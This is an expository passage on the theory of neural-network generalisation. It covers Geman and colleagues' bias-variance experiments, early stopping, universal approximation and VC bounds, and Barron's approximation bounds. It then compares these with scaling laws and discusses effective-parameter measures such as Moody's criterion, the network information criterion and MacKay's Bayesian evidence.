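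Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods again showed a clear tradeoff between bias and variance. A kernel method averages all the stored outputs, giving more weight to cases close to the new input. Its bandwidth determines how quickly the weight declines with distance. Increasing the bandwidth has much the same effect as increasing the number of neighbours.

The networks' error depended on training time as well as size. In a network with four hidden units, squared bias fell steadily during training while variance rose steadily. The total error was lowest after about 100 steps and then increased, although the fit to the training data kept improving.

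To compare networks of different sizes, Geman and colleagues stopped training each size at the number of steps that gave it the lowest total error. They averaged over 50 training sets at each size, except for the largest network, with 24 hidden units, which they trained only 10 times. The lowest error at any size was about 2, or roughly 40% of numerals misclassified. They reported that bias fell and variance rose as hidden units were added, but acknowledged that variance dipped among the largest networks. They attributed the dip to incomplete convergence and perhaps to stopping training early.

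The 24-unit network was large for this amount of data. Each hidden unit has 256 input weights and a constant, and each of the ten outputs has 24 weights and a constant, for a total of 24 × 257 + 10 × 25 = 6,418 weights. The training set contains only 200 × 10 = 2,000 target values. Any network with eight or more hidden units has more weights than target values. Such a network may be able to fit its training set exactly if trained for long enough, but training in these experiments stopped well before that.

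The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of size. If training stops when its error is lowest, a larger network may behave like a smaller one, with little of the extra variance that its additional weights could produce. The reported errors are also slightly too low, because the researchers used those same errors to choose the number of training steps.

### Why stopping early reduces variance

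The effect of early stopping is easy to calculate when the model is a single number w that estimates the mean μ of a population. Let ȳ be the average of N observations with noise variance σ². Start at w = 0 and move a fraction η of the remaining distance towards ȳ at each step:

w ← w + η(ȳ − w).

After t steps, w = sȳ, where s = 1 − (1 − η)ᵗ. The average of w over many samples is sμ, so

squared bias = (1 − s)²μ²,

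variance = s²σ²/N.

At the start, s is zero, and the estimate ignores the data and has no variance. As training continues, s approaches 1, the bias disappears and the variance rises to σ²/N. The total is lowest at

s = μ²/(μ² + σ²/N).

If μ = 1 and σ²/N = 0.25, the best value of s is 0.8. The squared bias is then 0.04 and the variance 0.16, for a total of 0.20, compared with 0.25 if training runs to convergence. With η = 0.1, the best time to stop is after about 15 steps. This calculation requires μ and σ², which are unknown in real problems, so practitioners usually watch the error on data kept out of training and stop when it begins to rise.

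Training a network from small random weights has a similar effect. In the numeral experiments the starting weights were between −0.1 and 0.1, so all the networks began with much the same output for every image. Each training step made them depend more on their own training sets. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) likewise describes the usual intuition that each step reduces bias and increases variance. It also discusses research on how gradient descent fits different components of a signal at different speeds. If the components it fits quickly are the ones that generalise, stopping early keeps most of them and excludes much of the noise.

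Geman and colleagues noticed the same pattern in emission tomography, a kind of medical imaging that reconstructs a picture from radiation counts. On a fine grid of pixels, the standard fitting algorithm first improves the picture and then makes it clearly worse, while the fit to the measurements keeps improving. In both cases, many solutions agree with the data almost equally well, and which one an algorithm reaches depends on chance details of the sample and the starting point.

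Later theory supports the claim about variance more firmly than the claim about bias. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) proves, in a simplified setting, that early stopping reduces overfitting to noisy labels by limiting variance, but notes that bias may not fall steadily during training. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) derives upper bounds on the error at different stopping times. Bias dominates the bound in one result, where training stops relatively early, and variance dominates in another, where it stops later. The exact tradeoff remains unknown even for logistic regression, which has no hidden units.

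### From the experiments to the dilemma

Geman and colleagues wanted to know whether networks could learn tasks such as recognising objects or understanding speech directly from raw data. Consistency theorems suggested that they could, given enough data. The 1992 argument is that these theorems have little practical value for hard tasks, for the following reasons:

1. A procedure that assumes little about the task can have low bias only if it can represent a very wide range of functions.
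2. A procedure with that much flexibility is sensitive to the particular examples in its training set, so its variance is high.
3. A larger training set reduces the variance, but for a hard perceptual task the necessary size is far beyond what anyone could collect.
4. The remaining way to reduce variance is to restrict the procedure to fewer functions. This introduces large bias unless the restriction suits the task.

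The dilemma is between a general procedure that needs too much data and a restricted one that is probably wrong. Geman and colleagues thought it could be escaped by using restrictions that exclude many functions but keep the correct one, or a good approximation to it. They concluded that designers must build the important properties of a perceptual task into the machine, and that finding those properties is a harder and more fundamental problem than learning.

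Geman and colleagues' main example was the recognition of every handwritten character that a person can read without ambiguity, whatever the writing tool, surface, size, orientation or lighting. By definition, the correct label is certain for each image, so there is no noise and the lowest possible error is zero. Consistency theorems apply to this task, so a suitable sequence of networks would eventually make no mistakes. But they thought that a large enough training set "exists only in theory".

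They also described the problem as one of extrapolation. Training data can never cover all possible images, since even a 16 × 16 grid of black and white pixels allows 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 10⁷⁷. A trained machine must therefore often respond to inputs unlike any in its training set. General-purpose methods usually do this by assuming continuity or simplicity, assumptions that may not suit the task.

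In the sine-wave task, the boundary found by a nearest-neighbour rule far to the left or right of the rectangle depends heavily on a few training points near the edge. With more data and more neighbours, it stabilises as a horizontal line instead of continuing the waves. The same failure can occur inside the rectangle if the number of waves increases while the sample size stays the same. A method that assumes a periodic boundary could solve both problems, but only because its designer anticipated the waves.

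Geman and colleagues thought flexible methods could work well on some problems. They described how engineers at General Motors used a decision-tree method to study 80 variables in a metal-casting process. With only 470 examples, the method identified settings that reduced the scrap rate by over 75%. The engineers only needed to find one range of settings that worked well, not to predict the result of every possible setting. Loan applications are another favourable case, because a lender may have many thousands of records and only about twenty variables. Perception is less favourable, because it involves far more variables and a much more complicated relation between input and output.

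### A better measure of distance

In a final experiment, Geman and colleagues tested whether built-in knowledge could help. They used the numerals again, without flipping any pixels, and compared a trained network with two versions of the nearest-neighbour rule.

The first version used Hamming distance, the number of pixels at which two images differ. This can be a poor measure of similarity between shapes. If a vertical stroke 16 pixels high and one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, 32 pixels change, though a reader would see the same stroke. The second version measured how much one image must be deformed to match another, which is often called elastic matching. Moving a whole image adds nothing to this distance, and slightly changing the angle of a stroke adds little.

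The network and the rule with Hamming distance performed almost equally well at their best settings, even though the researchers again chose the best number of training steps for each network. The rule with elastic matching made significantly fewer errors than either. Its only advantage was a better definition of which examples were similar, as it did not learn from more examples or combine them more flexibly.

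Elastic matching is a strong inductive bias, since it treats an image and a shifted copy as identical. This does no harm with numerals, because a digit's identity does not depend on its position, but it would be harmful in a task where the label did. Geman and colleagues reported that further experiments, with other methods and with networks that received local features of the image, also favoured elastic matching.

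The result is good evidence that suitable assumptions can compensate for a small sample. But all the training sets were small, so the result does not show whether a network with many more examples could have learned to ignore shifts and small distortions on its own.

### Theorems, experiments and guesses

The division of error into noise, squared bias and variance is a theorem that holds for every procedure and sample size, as long as the error is squared and the expectations are finite. It does not imply that lower bias must bring higher variance, because the total error is not fixed and a change to the procedure may reduce both terms. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), a master's thesis by Brady Neal, criticises textbooks for treating the tradeoff as universal.

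Mathematics also supports the link between low bias and flexibility, since only a network that grows with the sample can be consistent for every regression function. But a method needs this consistency only if it must succeed on every task. A designer who cares only about images or speech can accept bias on functions that never occur in those tasks.

The claim that flexibility increases variance has much weaker support for networks than for nearest-neighbour rules. The σ²/k formula for variance is exact for neighbours at fixed positions, but the evidence for networks in 1992 came from a few small experiments, not all of which agreed with the claim. The results on the noisy sine-wave task fit it well. According to Neal's thesis, however, variance was already falling between 7 and 15 hidden units on the noiseless version, and over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of sizes in the numeral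 experiment. Geman and colleagues suspected that early stopping and poor convergence were responsible. If they were right, the numeral results cannot confirm the expected rise either. Neal and colleagues later found that, in much larger networks, both bias and variance could fall as width increased.

The claim about sample sizes was a guess. None of the reported network experiments varied the number of training examples, which was always 100 for the sine wave and 200 for the numerals. An error rate of about 40% after 200 noisy examples is very weak evidence of the error rate after a million. Geman and colleagues cited theoretical calculations in which the number of examples needed was prohibitively large. But those numbers would be sufficient in the worst case, and a particular task might need fewer. They acknowledged that the figures were not tight and might be improved.

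The extrapolation argument has a similar weakness. No training set can cover 10⁷⁷ images, but almost all of those images look like random dots and will never occur as handwriting. How far a new numeral is from the training examples also depends on how one measures distance, as the elastic-matching experiment showed. A network could in principle learn a useful measure of similarity in its hidden layers, although Geman and colleagues saw little reason to expect hidden units to do better than other nonlinear devices.

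Their forecast for machine perception proved too pessimistic. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) found that the best general-purpose models transcribed handwritten medical forms with a median exact-match accuracy of about 85%. People still do better on harder material. In *WildHandBench* (2026), which covers handwritten text, tables and formulas, humans scored 77.09% and the best of 18 models scored 71.85%.

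Built-in structure remains useful, but designers need less of it when they have more data. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it does not have to learn separately what a stroke looks like in each place. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them, with fewer assumptions about how images are organised. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) notes that vision transformers therefore need more training data than convolutional networks. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), they can match or exceed strong convolutional networks when trained on enough images.

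## How many hidden units and training examples are needed

Geman and colleagues could only guess how much data a flexible network would need. Several theorems from 1989 to 1994 address the question more generally, covering how large a network must be to approximate a given function and how many examples it takes to find that network.

### What a large enough network can represent

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a well-known version of the universal approximation theorem. Let f be any continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let the hidden units have any continuous S-shaped activation function. Then for every tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer has an output within ε of f(x) for every x.

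In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) extended the result to functions that may have jumps, a class that includes almost any function that could arise in practice. For any such function f, some network is within ε of f except on a set of inputs with probability below ε. They also proved that a network with N hidden units can reproduce any N outputs exactly at N distinct inputs. A network therefore never needs more hidden units than training cases to fit its training set exactly, including the noise.

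The reason the theorem holds is easy to see with one input. A hidden unit with a very large input weight is almost a step function, and a sum of step functions is a staircase. If x runs from 0 to 1 and the slope of f stays between -1 and 1, a staircase with ten flat pieces of equal width can stay within 0.05 of f. This approach is impractical with many inputs, because dividing each of ten inputs into ten intervals produces ten billion cells.

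Cybenko proves by contradiction that networks can approximate any continuous function, without constructing a network. If they could not approximate some continuous function, then by a standard theorem there would be a distribution of positive and negative charge over the inputs, not zero everywhere, such that the output of every possible hidden unit, weighted by the charge, totals zero. A very steep hidden unit outputs 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so the total charge on each side of every plane would have to be zero. Only a charge of zero everywhere has that property, which is a contradiction.

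The proof does not show how many hidden units are needed. Cybenko suspected that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms", and Hornik and colleagues said their results did not address the question. They still concluded that the successes of networks were not "just flukes" but reflected a general ability to approximate functions. Kuan notes that polynomials and Fourier series have the same ability, so it is a weak explanation of the networks' success. The theorem also concerns a function whose value is known at every point, whereas an estimator has only N noisy examples of it.

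### Letting the network grow with the sample

In 1990, White proved that networks are consistent estimators if their size grows at a suitable rate with the sample size. Geman and colleagues outline how such a proof works.

Let R(f) be the expected squared error of a function f, and let T(f) be its training error. Among all networks with n hidden units, let f̂ have the lowest training error and f* the lowest expected error. Let δ be the largest difference between R and T for any network of this size. Then:

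1. R(f̂) ≤ T(f̂) + δ, by the definition of δ.
2. T(f̂) ≤ T(f*), because no network of this size has a lower training error than f̂.
3. T(f*) ≤ R(f*) + δ, again by the definition of δ.

Together these give R(f̂) ≤ R(f*) + 2δ. Subtracting the noise in y from both sides leaves

E[(f̂(x) − m(x))²] ≤ E[(f*(x) − m(x))²] + 2δ,

where m is the regression function. The first term on the right goes to zero as n increases, by the universal approximation theorem. The remaining task is to show that δ also goes to zero.

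The proof needs a uniform law of large numbers, which applies to every network of the given size at once. The ordinary law implies that training error approaches expected error for a function chosen before seeing the data, but training chooses f̂ because its training error is low.

One way to prove such a law is to pick a finite number of networks so that every other network is close to one of them. If each case's loss is between 0 and 1, the probability that a single network's training error differs from its expected error by more than t is at most 2e^(−2Nt²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. For a collection of K networks, the probability that any of them differs by this much is at most K times as large. If a network has W weights and each can take 1,000 values, then K = 1000^W and the bound is

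2 exp(6.9W − 2Nt²).

For fixed t, this goes to zero if N grows faster than W. Real weights are continuous, so the proof uses finer and finer grids, and the network has to grow a little more slowly than this formula suggests.

The bound is very conservative. With 10,000 cases and t = 0.05, it is below 0.001 for a network with six weights, but for a network with eight it is above 1 and therefore useless.

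Geman and colleagues point out that consistency is little help in choosing a network for a particular data set. They describe cross-validation as the most widely studied alternative. In its basic form, the analyst leaves out one case, trains a network on the other N − 1 and measures its error on the omitted case. The analyst repeats this for every case, averages the errors and chooses the network size with the lowest average. The method often works very well, but it can require N training runs for each size, and it had much weaker theoretical support than consistency did.

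### VC dimension and the size of the sample

For classification, we can count functions without using a grid of weights. Two networks that give the same labels to all the training inputs have the same training error, so we only need to count the different ways the networks can label those inputs.

A family of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. Straight lines can produce all eight labellings of three points at the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points in the plane allows all sixteen. For example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore three.

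A family with VC dimension v can produce all 2^N labellings of some set of N points only if N is at most v. For larger N, it can produce at most (eN/v)^v labellings, which grows much more slowly than 2^N. As N grows, low training error therefore becomes evidence of generalisation, because the family could not have matched most other labellings of the same cases.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied this theory to networks of threshold units, which output one of two values depending on whether their total input exceeds a threshold. They multiplied together the number of ways each unit could label the points, given the outputs of the units before it, and so showed that a network with W weights and U units (the hidden units plus the output unit) has a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eU).

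Their main result concerns a network that correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its training examples. If the number of examples is at least

N = (32W/ε) ln(32U/ε),

then the network will almost certainly classify at least a fraction 1 − ε of new cases correctly. The probability that this fails is at most 8e^(−1.5W).

Consider a network that decides whether a 16 × 16 image shows a particular digit. With 24 hidden units and one output, it has 24 × 257 + 25 = 6,193 weights and U = 25. For 90% accuracy on new images, ε = 0.1, so the required number of examples is

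(32 × 6,193/0.1) × ln(8,000) ≈ 17.8 million.

The collection that Geman and colleagues used had only 1,200 images.

Baum and Haussler were sure that the constant 32 was too large, and suspected that the logarithm was unnecessary in practice. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula becomes W/ε, or about 62,000 examples in this case. This agrees with the engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb of ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. Baum and Haussler also showed that if training leaves most weights at exactly zero, W can be the number of nonzero weights, although the logarithm still depends on the network's original size.

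A second theorem gives a lower bound. For networks with one hidden layer, any learning algorithm that uses fewer than about W/ε examples will sometimes fail on some distribution that the network could classify perfectly. That distribution may be an artificial one constructed to make the algorithm fail, so some real tasks may need fewer examples. Similarly, the upper bound is large partly because it has to hold for every distribution and every algorithm.

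The upper bound also requires a low training error, a condition that noisy tasks can't meet. If 30% of labels are effectively random errors, a network that has learned the correct pattern will still get about 30% of its training cases wrong, so the result for ε = 0.1 doesn't apply to it. The bound also gives no guarantee for networks with more weights than training examples, although later bounds based on the size of the weights sometimes can.

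### Barron's bound on the number of hidden units

VC bounds compare a network with its own training error, but they do not say how large a network must be to make that error low. Andrew Barron addressed this for functions that do not oscillate too much. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measured oscillation by writing f as a combination of waves:

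f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) F(ω) dω.

Here ω lists the frequency of a wave along each of the d inputs, and F(ω) gives its strength. The constant C_f is the total strength of all the waves, weighted by their frequency:

C_f = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω.

For a single wave cos(a·x), C_f is the length of the vector a, so doubling the frequency doubles C_f.

Barron proved that if the inputs lie within a distance r of the origin, then for every n there is a network with n hidden units whose mean squared distance from f is at most

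(2rC_f)²/n.

When r = 1 and C_f = 1, a network with 100 hidden units can achieve an error of 0.04 or less, whether it has two inputs or two thousand.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the σ²/k formula for nearest neighbours. A function with finite C_f can be approximated to any accuracy by an average of many hidden units, each multiplied by a number no larger than about 2rC_f. Averaging n of these scaled units, drawn at random, gives an expected squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/n. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected error, so some network with n hidden units meets this bound.

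The distribution from which to draw the units depends on f, which is the crucial difference from methods with fixed building blocks, such as polynomial regression. Barron proved that for any fixed set of n functions, there is some f with C_f ≤ C whose squared approximation error is at least of order (C/d)² (1/n)^(2/d). With ten inputs, halving the worst-case error can therefore take 32 times as many functions, while halving the bound for networks takes twice as many units.

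The reason is that a space with many inputs has so many directions. Waves with the same frequency but different directions can be uncorrelated, and the number of such waves grows exponentially with d. Given any n fixed functions and 2n uncorrelated waves, the best fit to at least one of the waves will miss half or more of its squared size. A hidden unit's input weights are adjustable, so it can align with whichever direction the target function requires.

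This comparison is about how quickly the error falls, and it does not show that fixed functions do badly at any particular n. The constant Barron proved for the lower bound is tiny. When C = 1 and d = 10, the bound guarantees only that the error is at least about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for n = 1, and this minimum is even smaller for larger n.

### Balancing the network against the sample

A larger network can come closer to the regression function, but it has more weights to estimate. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, combined the two effects. Apart from constant factors, the expected squared distance between the fitted network and the regression function is at most

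C_f²/n + (nd/N) log N.

The first term is the approximation error, which corresponds to squared bias, and the second is the estimation error, which corresponds to variance. The estimation error is roughly the number of weights, nd, divided by the number of training cases, times a logarithmic factor. The result assumes that y lies in a known range, that the network's weights are suitably bounded, and that training finds the minimum.

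Suppose that C_f = 1, d = 10 and N = 10,000. If the constants are dropped, the bound changes with the number of hidden units as follows:

| Hidden units | Approximation term | Estimation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The sum is lowest where the two terms are equal, at

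n = C_f √(N/(d log N)),

which is about 10 in this example. The network then has 121 weights, or one for every 83 training cases. The sum of 0.19 is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because the true constants could make it much larger.

With the best number of hidden units n, the bound is proportional to C_f √((d/N) log N). Ignoring the logarithm, four times as much data halves the bound, whatever the number of inputs d. For functions only known to have bounded first derivatives, the best error rate any method can achieve is N^(−2/(2+d)). With ten inputs, halving that error takes 64 times as much data.

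C_f is usually unknown, so an analyst cannot calculate the best n directly. Barron showed that choosing n and the weights to minimise training error plus a suitable complexity penalty gives a bound of the same order.

### Which functions have a small C_f

Networks avoid the usual increase in difficulty as dimension grows, partly because their units adapt and partly because the condition on C_f excludes many functions. A function has a finite C_f on any bounded region if it has continuous derivatives up to order d/2 + 2, with d/2 rounded down (order seven for ten inputs). Even then, C_f may be exponentially large in d, which makes the number of units needed exponentially large too.

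In Barron's examples, a function that depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs has a C_f that does not increase with the number of inputs, d. For the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2), C_f is at most √d. But for most functions that depend only on the distance from a central point, C_f grows exponentially with d. Adding the square of each input as an extra input can prevent this growth, since the squared distance is then a weighted sum of the inputs. This agrees with Geman and colleagues' argument that the choice of representation can matter more than the learning method.

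A task may be easier than a large estimate of C_f suggests. One of Barron's methods for functions of bit strings gives no useful limit for the majority function, which indicates whether at least half the bits are ones, even though a single threshold unit can compute that function exactly. Barron also suggested that networks with more layers might do well on some functions for which the bound for one hidden layer is poor.

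To calculate C_f for recognising faces or predicting text, we would have to know the function that the network is being trained to approximate. Barron argued that many functions in science and engineering should have a moderate C_f, because people build them from simpler functions by sums, products and similar operations. This argument is reasonable for formulas that people write down, but it is weaker evidence about perception.

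The theorem also leaves open whether training can find the right hidden units. Barron used a result by Lee Jones to show that adding units one at a time, fitting each to the remaining error, still achieves an approximation error of order C_f²/n. This makes the search much smaller, but finding even a single good unit can be hard with many inputs. In 1993, no known algorithm provably gave accurate estimates for this class of functions in time polynomial in d. Barron's results explain how adaptive units could succeed with a modest number of weights and examples, but they don't show that gradient descent would find those units.

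### Comparison with scaling laws

Scaling laws approach the same question empirically. Researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, then fit a formula to the losses. A common form is

loss = E + A/W^α + B/N^β,

where W is the number of weights, N is the amount of training data, and the researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the results. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula of this kind to language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

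Adding weights or data cannot bring the loss below the constant E. Barron's bound has no such constant because it measures distance from the regression function. Adding the variance of y turns it into a bound on the expected squared error on new cases, and the two formulas then have a similar structure.

In Barron's bound, the estimation term (nd/N) log N increases with the size of the network, so for any fixed data set there is a best size. In the scaling law, the data term B/N^β does not depend on W, so a larger network always has a lower predicted loss. The two results are compatible because Barron's formula is an upper limit, and the actual error of a large network may be far below it. The fitted scaling law is reliable only for the range of sizes and training methods tested.

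A scaling law implies a best network size when computing power is limited. If training takes an amount of computation C proportional to W × N, the loss for a given C is lowest when W is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and N is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, the number of weights and the amount of data should grow at the same rate. In Barron's formula, the data instead grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden units, because the formula is designed to limit estimation error and ignores the computation needed for training.

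The losses in a scaling law are measured on trained networks, so they include any error from imperfect training. Barron's theorem leaves out this error because it describes an ideal procedure that always finds the best weights. The fitted exponents do not explain why the loss falls as W increases, since a steady fall is compatible with many different accounts of what the extra weights are doing.

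## Measuring the complexity that a fit actually uses

Counting weights is a sensible way to measure flexibility if every weight is free to take the value that best fits the training data. Bishop advised that training cases should far outnumber adjustable weights. Sarle suggested 30 cases per weight, or about 190,000 cases for the 24-unit network in the numeral experiments. But practitioners often penalise large weights or stop training early. Some combinations of weights then barely move from their starting values, so a network with thousands of weights can behave as if it had far fewer.

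### Directions that the data determine

Let E(w) be half the sum of the squared training errors, with its minimum at ŵ. Close to ŵ, the matrix of second derivatives of E, called the Hessian, describes the shape of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along direction i. If wᵢ now stands for the position along direction i, not for a single weight, then

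E(w) ≈ E(ŵ) + ½ Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)².

Weight decay adds the penalty ½α Σᵢ wᵢ², where α sets its strength. At the new minimum the derivative along each direction is zero:

λᵢ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) + αwᵢ = 0, so wᵢ = ŵᵢ × λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

If λᵢ is much larger than α, wᵢ stays close to ŵᵢ, the value that the data favour. If λᵢ is much smaller, the penalty pulls wᵢ almost to zero. The effective number of parameters is the sum of these fractions:

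p_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient descent from zero with learning rate η covers a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ of the distance to ŵᵢ in t steps, so it approaches ŵᵢ quickly along sharply curved directions and slowly along flat ones. The table compares the two methods for a model with five weights, using α = 1 for weight decay and η = 0.01 for early stopping.

| Curvature λ | Fraction with weight decay | Fraction after 100 steps |
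|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.634 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total | 2.50 | 2.74 |

With weight decay, the five weights count as 2.5. The count also depends on the amount of data, because E is a sum over training cases. Ten times as many similar cases would make every eigenvalue ten times larger and raise the count to about 3.5.

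This sum can be called a number of parameters because of how the fit responds to the data. Suppose we raise one training output yₙ slightly and refit the model, and let hₙ be the change in the fitted value f(xₙ) per unit change in yₙ. For a model that is linear in its weights, the hₙ add up to p_eff. If the model is a single constant, fitted by taking the mean, each hₙ is 1/N and the total is 1. If the model fits every output exactly, each hₙ is 1 and the total is N. In this approximation, the 24-unit network can have at most 2,000 effective parameters, because it had only 2,000 target values.

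A fraction near 1 shows that the data determined the network's position along that direction, but not how the direction affects what the network computes. A direction usually mixes weights from many hidden units. In a numeral network, moving along one direction might change the response to loops, slanted strokes and thick lines together. The eigenvalue measures only how much the training loss would rise with such a move. Two networks with the same eigenvalues may therefore compute their outputs in different ways.

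### Estimating test error from training error

The effective number of parameters also predicts how much training error understates test error. Suppose that yₙ = m(xₙ) + εₙ, where the noise εₙ has variance σ², and that we test the fitted function on new outputs at the same inputs. The old noise influenced the fit, but the new noise did not. On average, the mean squared error on the new outputs is therefore higher than the training error by

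(2/N) Σₙ Cov(yₙ, f(xₙ)).

For a linear model each covariance is σ²hₙ, which gives

expected test error = expected training error + 2σ²p_eff/N.

With 50 cases and 2.5 effective parameters, the correction is 0.1σ². Counting all five weights would double it.

Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, extended this formula to nonlinear networks. His derivation treats the noise as a small disturbance to a fit on noise-free data and keeps terms up to second order. The noise must have finite variance but need not be normally distributed. His general expression for p_eff includes the curvature of the network's output with respect to its weights, which the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) leaves out.

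That omission mattered in Moody's simulation. He generated ten training sets of 50 cases from a sum of three S-shaped units plus noise, and fitted a network of the same form with various amounts of weight decay. He then calculated the number of parameters implied by the measured training and test errors. The general expression agreed with this number to within experimental error, but the simple sum agreed only when the weight decay was very strong.

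Both versions assume that the test inputs are the same as the training inputs. A very flexible network can do well at those inputs while its output swings wildly between them, and the formula leaves out the errors in between. David MacKay, a physicist then working on a Bayesian alternative, gave this as the reason Moody's estimate does not always predict generalisation well.

### When the model is misspecified

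Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, allowed for new inputs, a general loss function and a network that cannot represent the true relation. Their criterion uses the matrices from White's limit law, where A is the curvature of the expected loss at w* and B is the covariance of the gradient for a single case. It estimates the expected loss as

training loss + tr(BA⁻¹)/N,

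where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The correction has two equal parts. Because ŵ varies around w* with covariance A⁻¹BA⁻¹/N, its expected loss is higher than that of w* by tr(BA⁻¹)/(2N) on average. Its training loss is lower than that of w* by the same amount on average, because ŵ was fitted to the training sample.

If the model is correct and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, A and B are equal and the trace is the number of weights. Up to a constant factor, the criterion is then Akaike's information criterion, a standard method for choosing between statistical models. If the model is misspecified, the count can exceed the number of weights. For the straight line fitted to x² between 0 and 1, the trace is 18/7 times twice the mean squared error, so the line's two coefficients count as about 2.6 parameters.

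The criterion works only for nested models, such as networks of increasing size in which each can reproduce the smaller ones. On a single training set, the gap between training loss and expected loss contains a random term of order 1/√N as well as the correction of order 1/N. With 10,000 cases, the random term is roughly 100 times larger. Murata and colleagues argue that all the models in a nested series share this random term, so it cancels when an analyst compares them. It does not cancel between different kinds of network, and they complain that many users of Akaike's criterion were unaware of this.

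Analysts most need the criterion when the network has more hidden units than it needs, but the formula also fails in that case, because A has no inverse. Murata and colleagues expected that a limiting value of the trace would still work, but did not prove it. Singular learning theory replaces the count with the learning coefficient.

### Bayesian evidence

MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* compares networks by their evidence, which is the probability of the observed training outputs averaged over a network's prior. The prior is a probability distribution over the weights before anyone has seen the data, and a Bayesian analysis uses the data to update it to a posterior. Weight decay corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, with variance 1/α when the loss is in units of the noise variance.

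When the posterior has a single narrow peak,

evidence ≈ likelihood of the best fit × Occam factor.

For one weight, the Occam factor is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the prior allows a range of 10 and the data narrow it to 0.1, the factor is 1/100. Adding that weight is worthwhile only if it makes the data more than 100 times as probable.

A weight that the data leave undetermined barely reduces the marginal likelihood, because its posterior is nearly as wide as its prior. Apart from a term for the size of the fitted weights, direction i multiplies the marginal likelihood by √(α/(λᵢ + α)). When α = 1, this factor is about 0.1 for a curvature λᵢ of 100 and 0.995 for a curvature of 0.01.

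The sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) reappears when we ask which α gives the highest evidence. At the best values,

α = p_eff/Σᵢwᵢ² and σ² = (sum of squared training errors)/(N − p_eff).

The formula for σ² is the usual estimate of noise in a regression, with p_eff in place of the number of coefficients. An analyst can alternate between training the network and updating these two values, without holding back any data for validation.

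MacKay tested the evidence on a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same curve-fitting problem. The networks with the lowest training error did not generalise best, but the evidence and the test error were closely correlated. The correlation was much weaker when he forced all the weights to decay at the same rate, a poor prior for a network whose layers have different roles. He acknowledged that no theory yet connected evidence with generalisation.

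Although MacKay and Moody use the same count, they penalise it differently. On the scale of the log-likelihood, Moody's correction is p_eff, while under certain assumptions about the eigenvalues MacKay's is

½ p_eff (ln(N/p_eff) + 1).

With 10,000 cases and ten effective parameters, these are 10 and about 40, so the evidence favours simpler models. Isabelle Guyon, who collected the numerals that Geman and colleagues used, had used a formula of the same form, based on VC theory. She told MacKay that the constants she had found by experiment were close to his.

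The evidence depends on the prior and the noise model. MacKay's way of calculating it assumes that the posterior is roughly normal around its peak, which may not be true for a network with more units than it needs. *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* also objects that choosing one best α is an unnecessary approximation, because the exact posterior averages over all values of α and the integral is easy to calculate.

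### Reading the importance of inputs from a fit

MacKay and the statistician Radford Neal developed this approach into automatic relevance determination, an early attempt to learn from a trained network which inputs matter. Each input has its own decay constant, which applies to all the weights from that input to the hidden units. The analyst sets these constants by maximising the evidence. If an input does not help predict the output, its constant rises during fitting and its weights shrink towards zero.

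For a single weight, let z be the unpenalised estimate divided by its standard error. Substituting wᵢ = ŵᵢλᵢ/(λᵢ + α) into the formula for α shows that α is finite only if z² is greater than 1. The fitted weight is then the unpenalised estimate multiplied by 1 − 1/z², so an estimate three standard errors from zero keeps 89% of its size. An estimate less than one standard error from zero is set to zero.

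One standard error is a lenient threshold. If a weight's true value is zero, its estimate will still exceed the threshold about 32% of the time, although the weight will usually be small afterwards. An input that survives is therefore not necessarily relevant. The procedure may also discard a relevant input because another supplies nearly the same information, as when a lender records income both before and after tax. The constants also depend on the units of measurement, so analysts should rescale the inputs first. Even a correct ranking of the inputs would not show how the hidden units combine them.

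### Weight size and the number of weights

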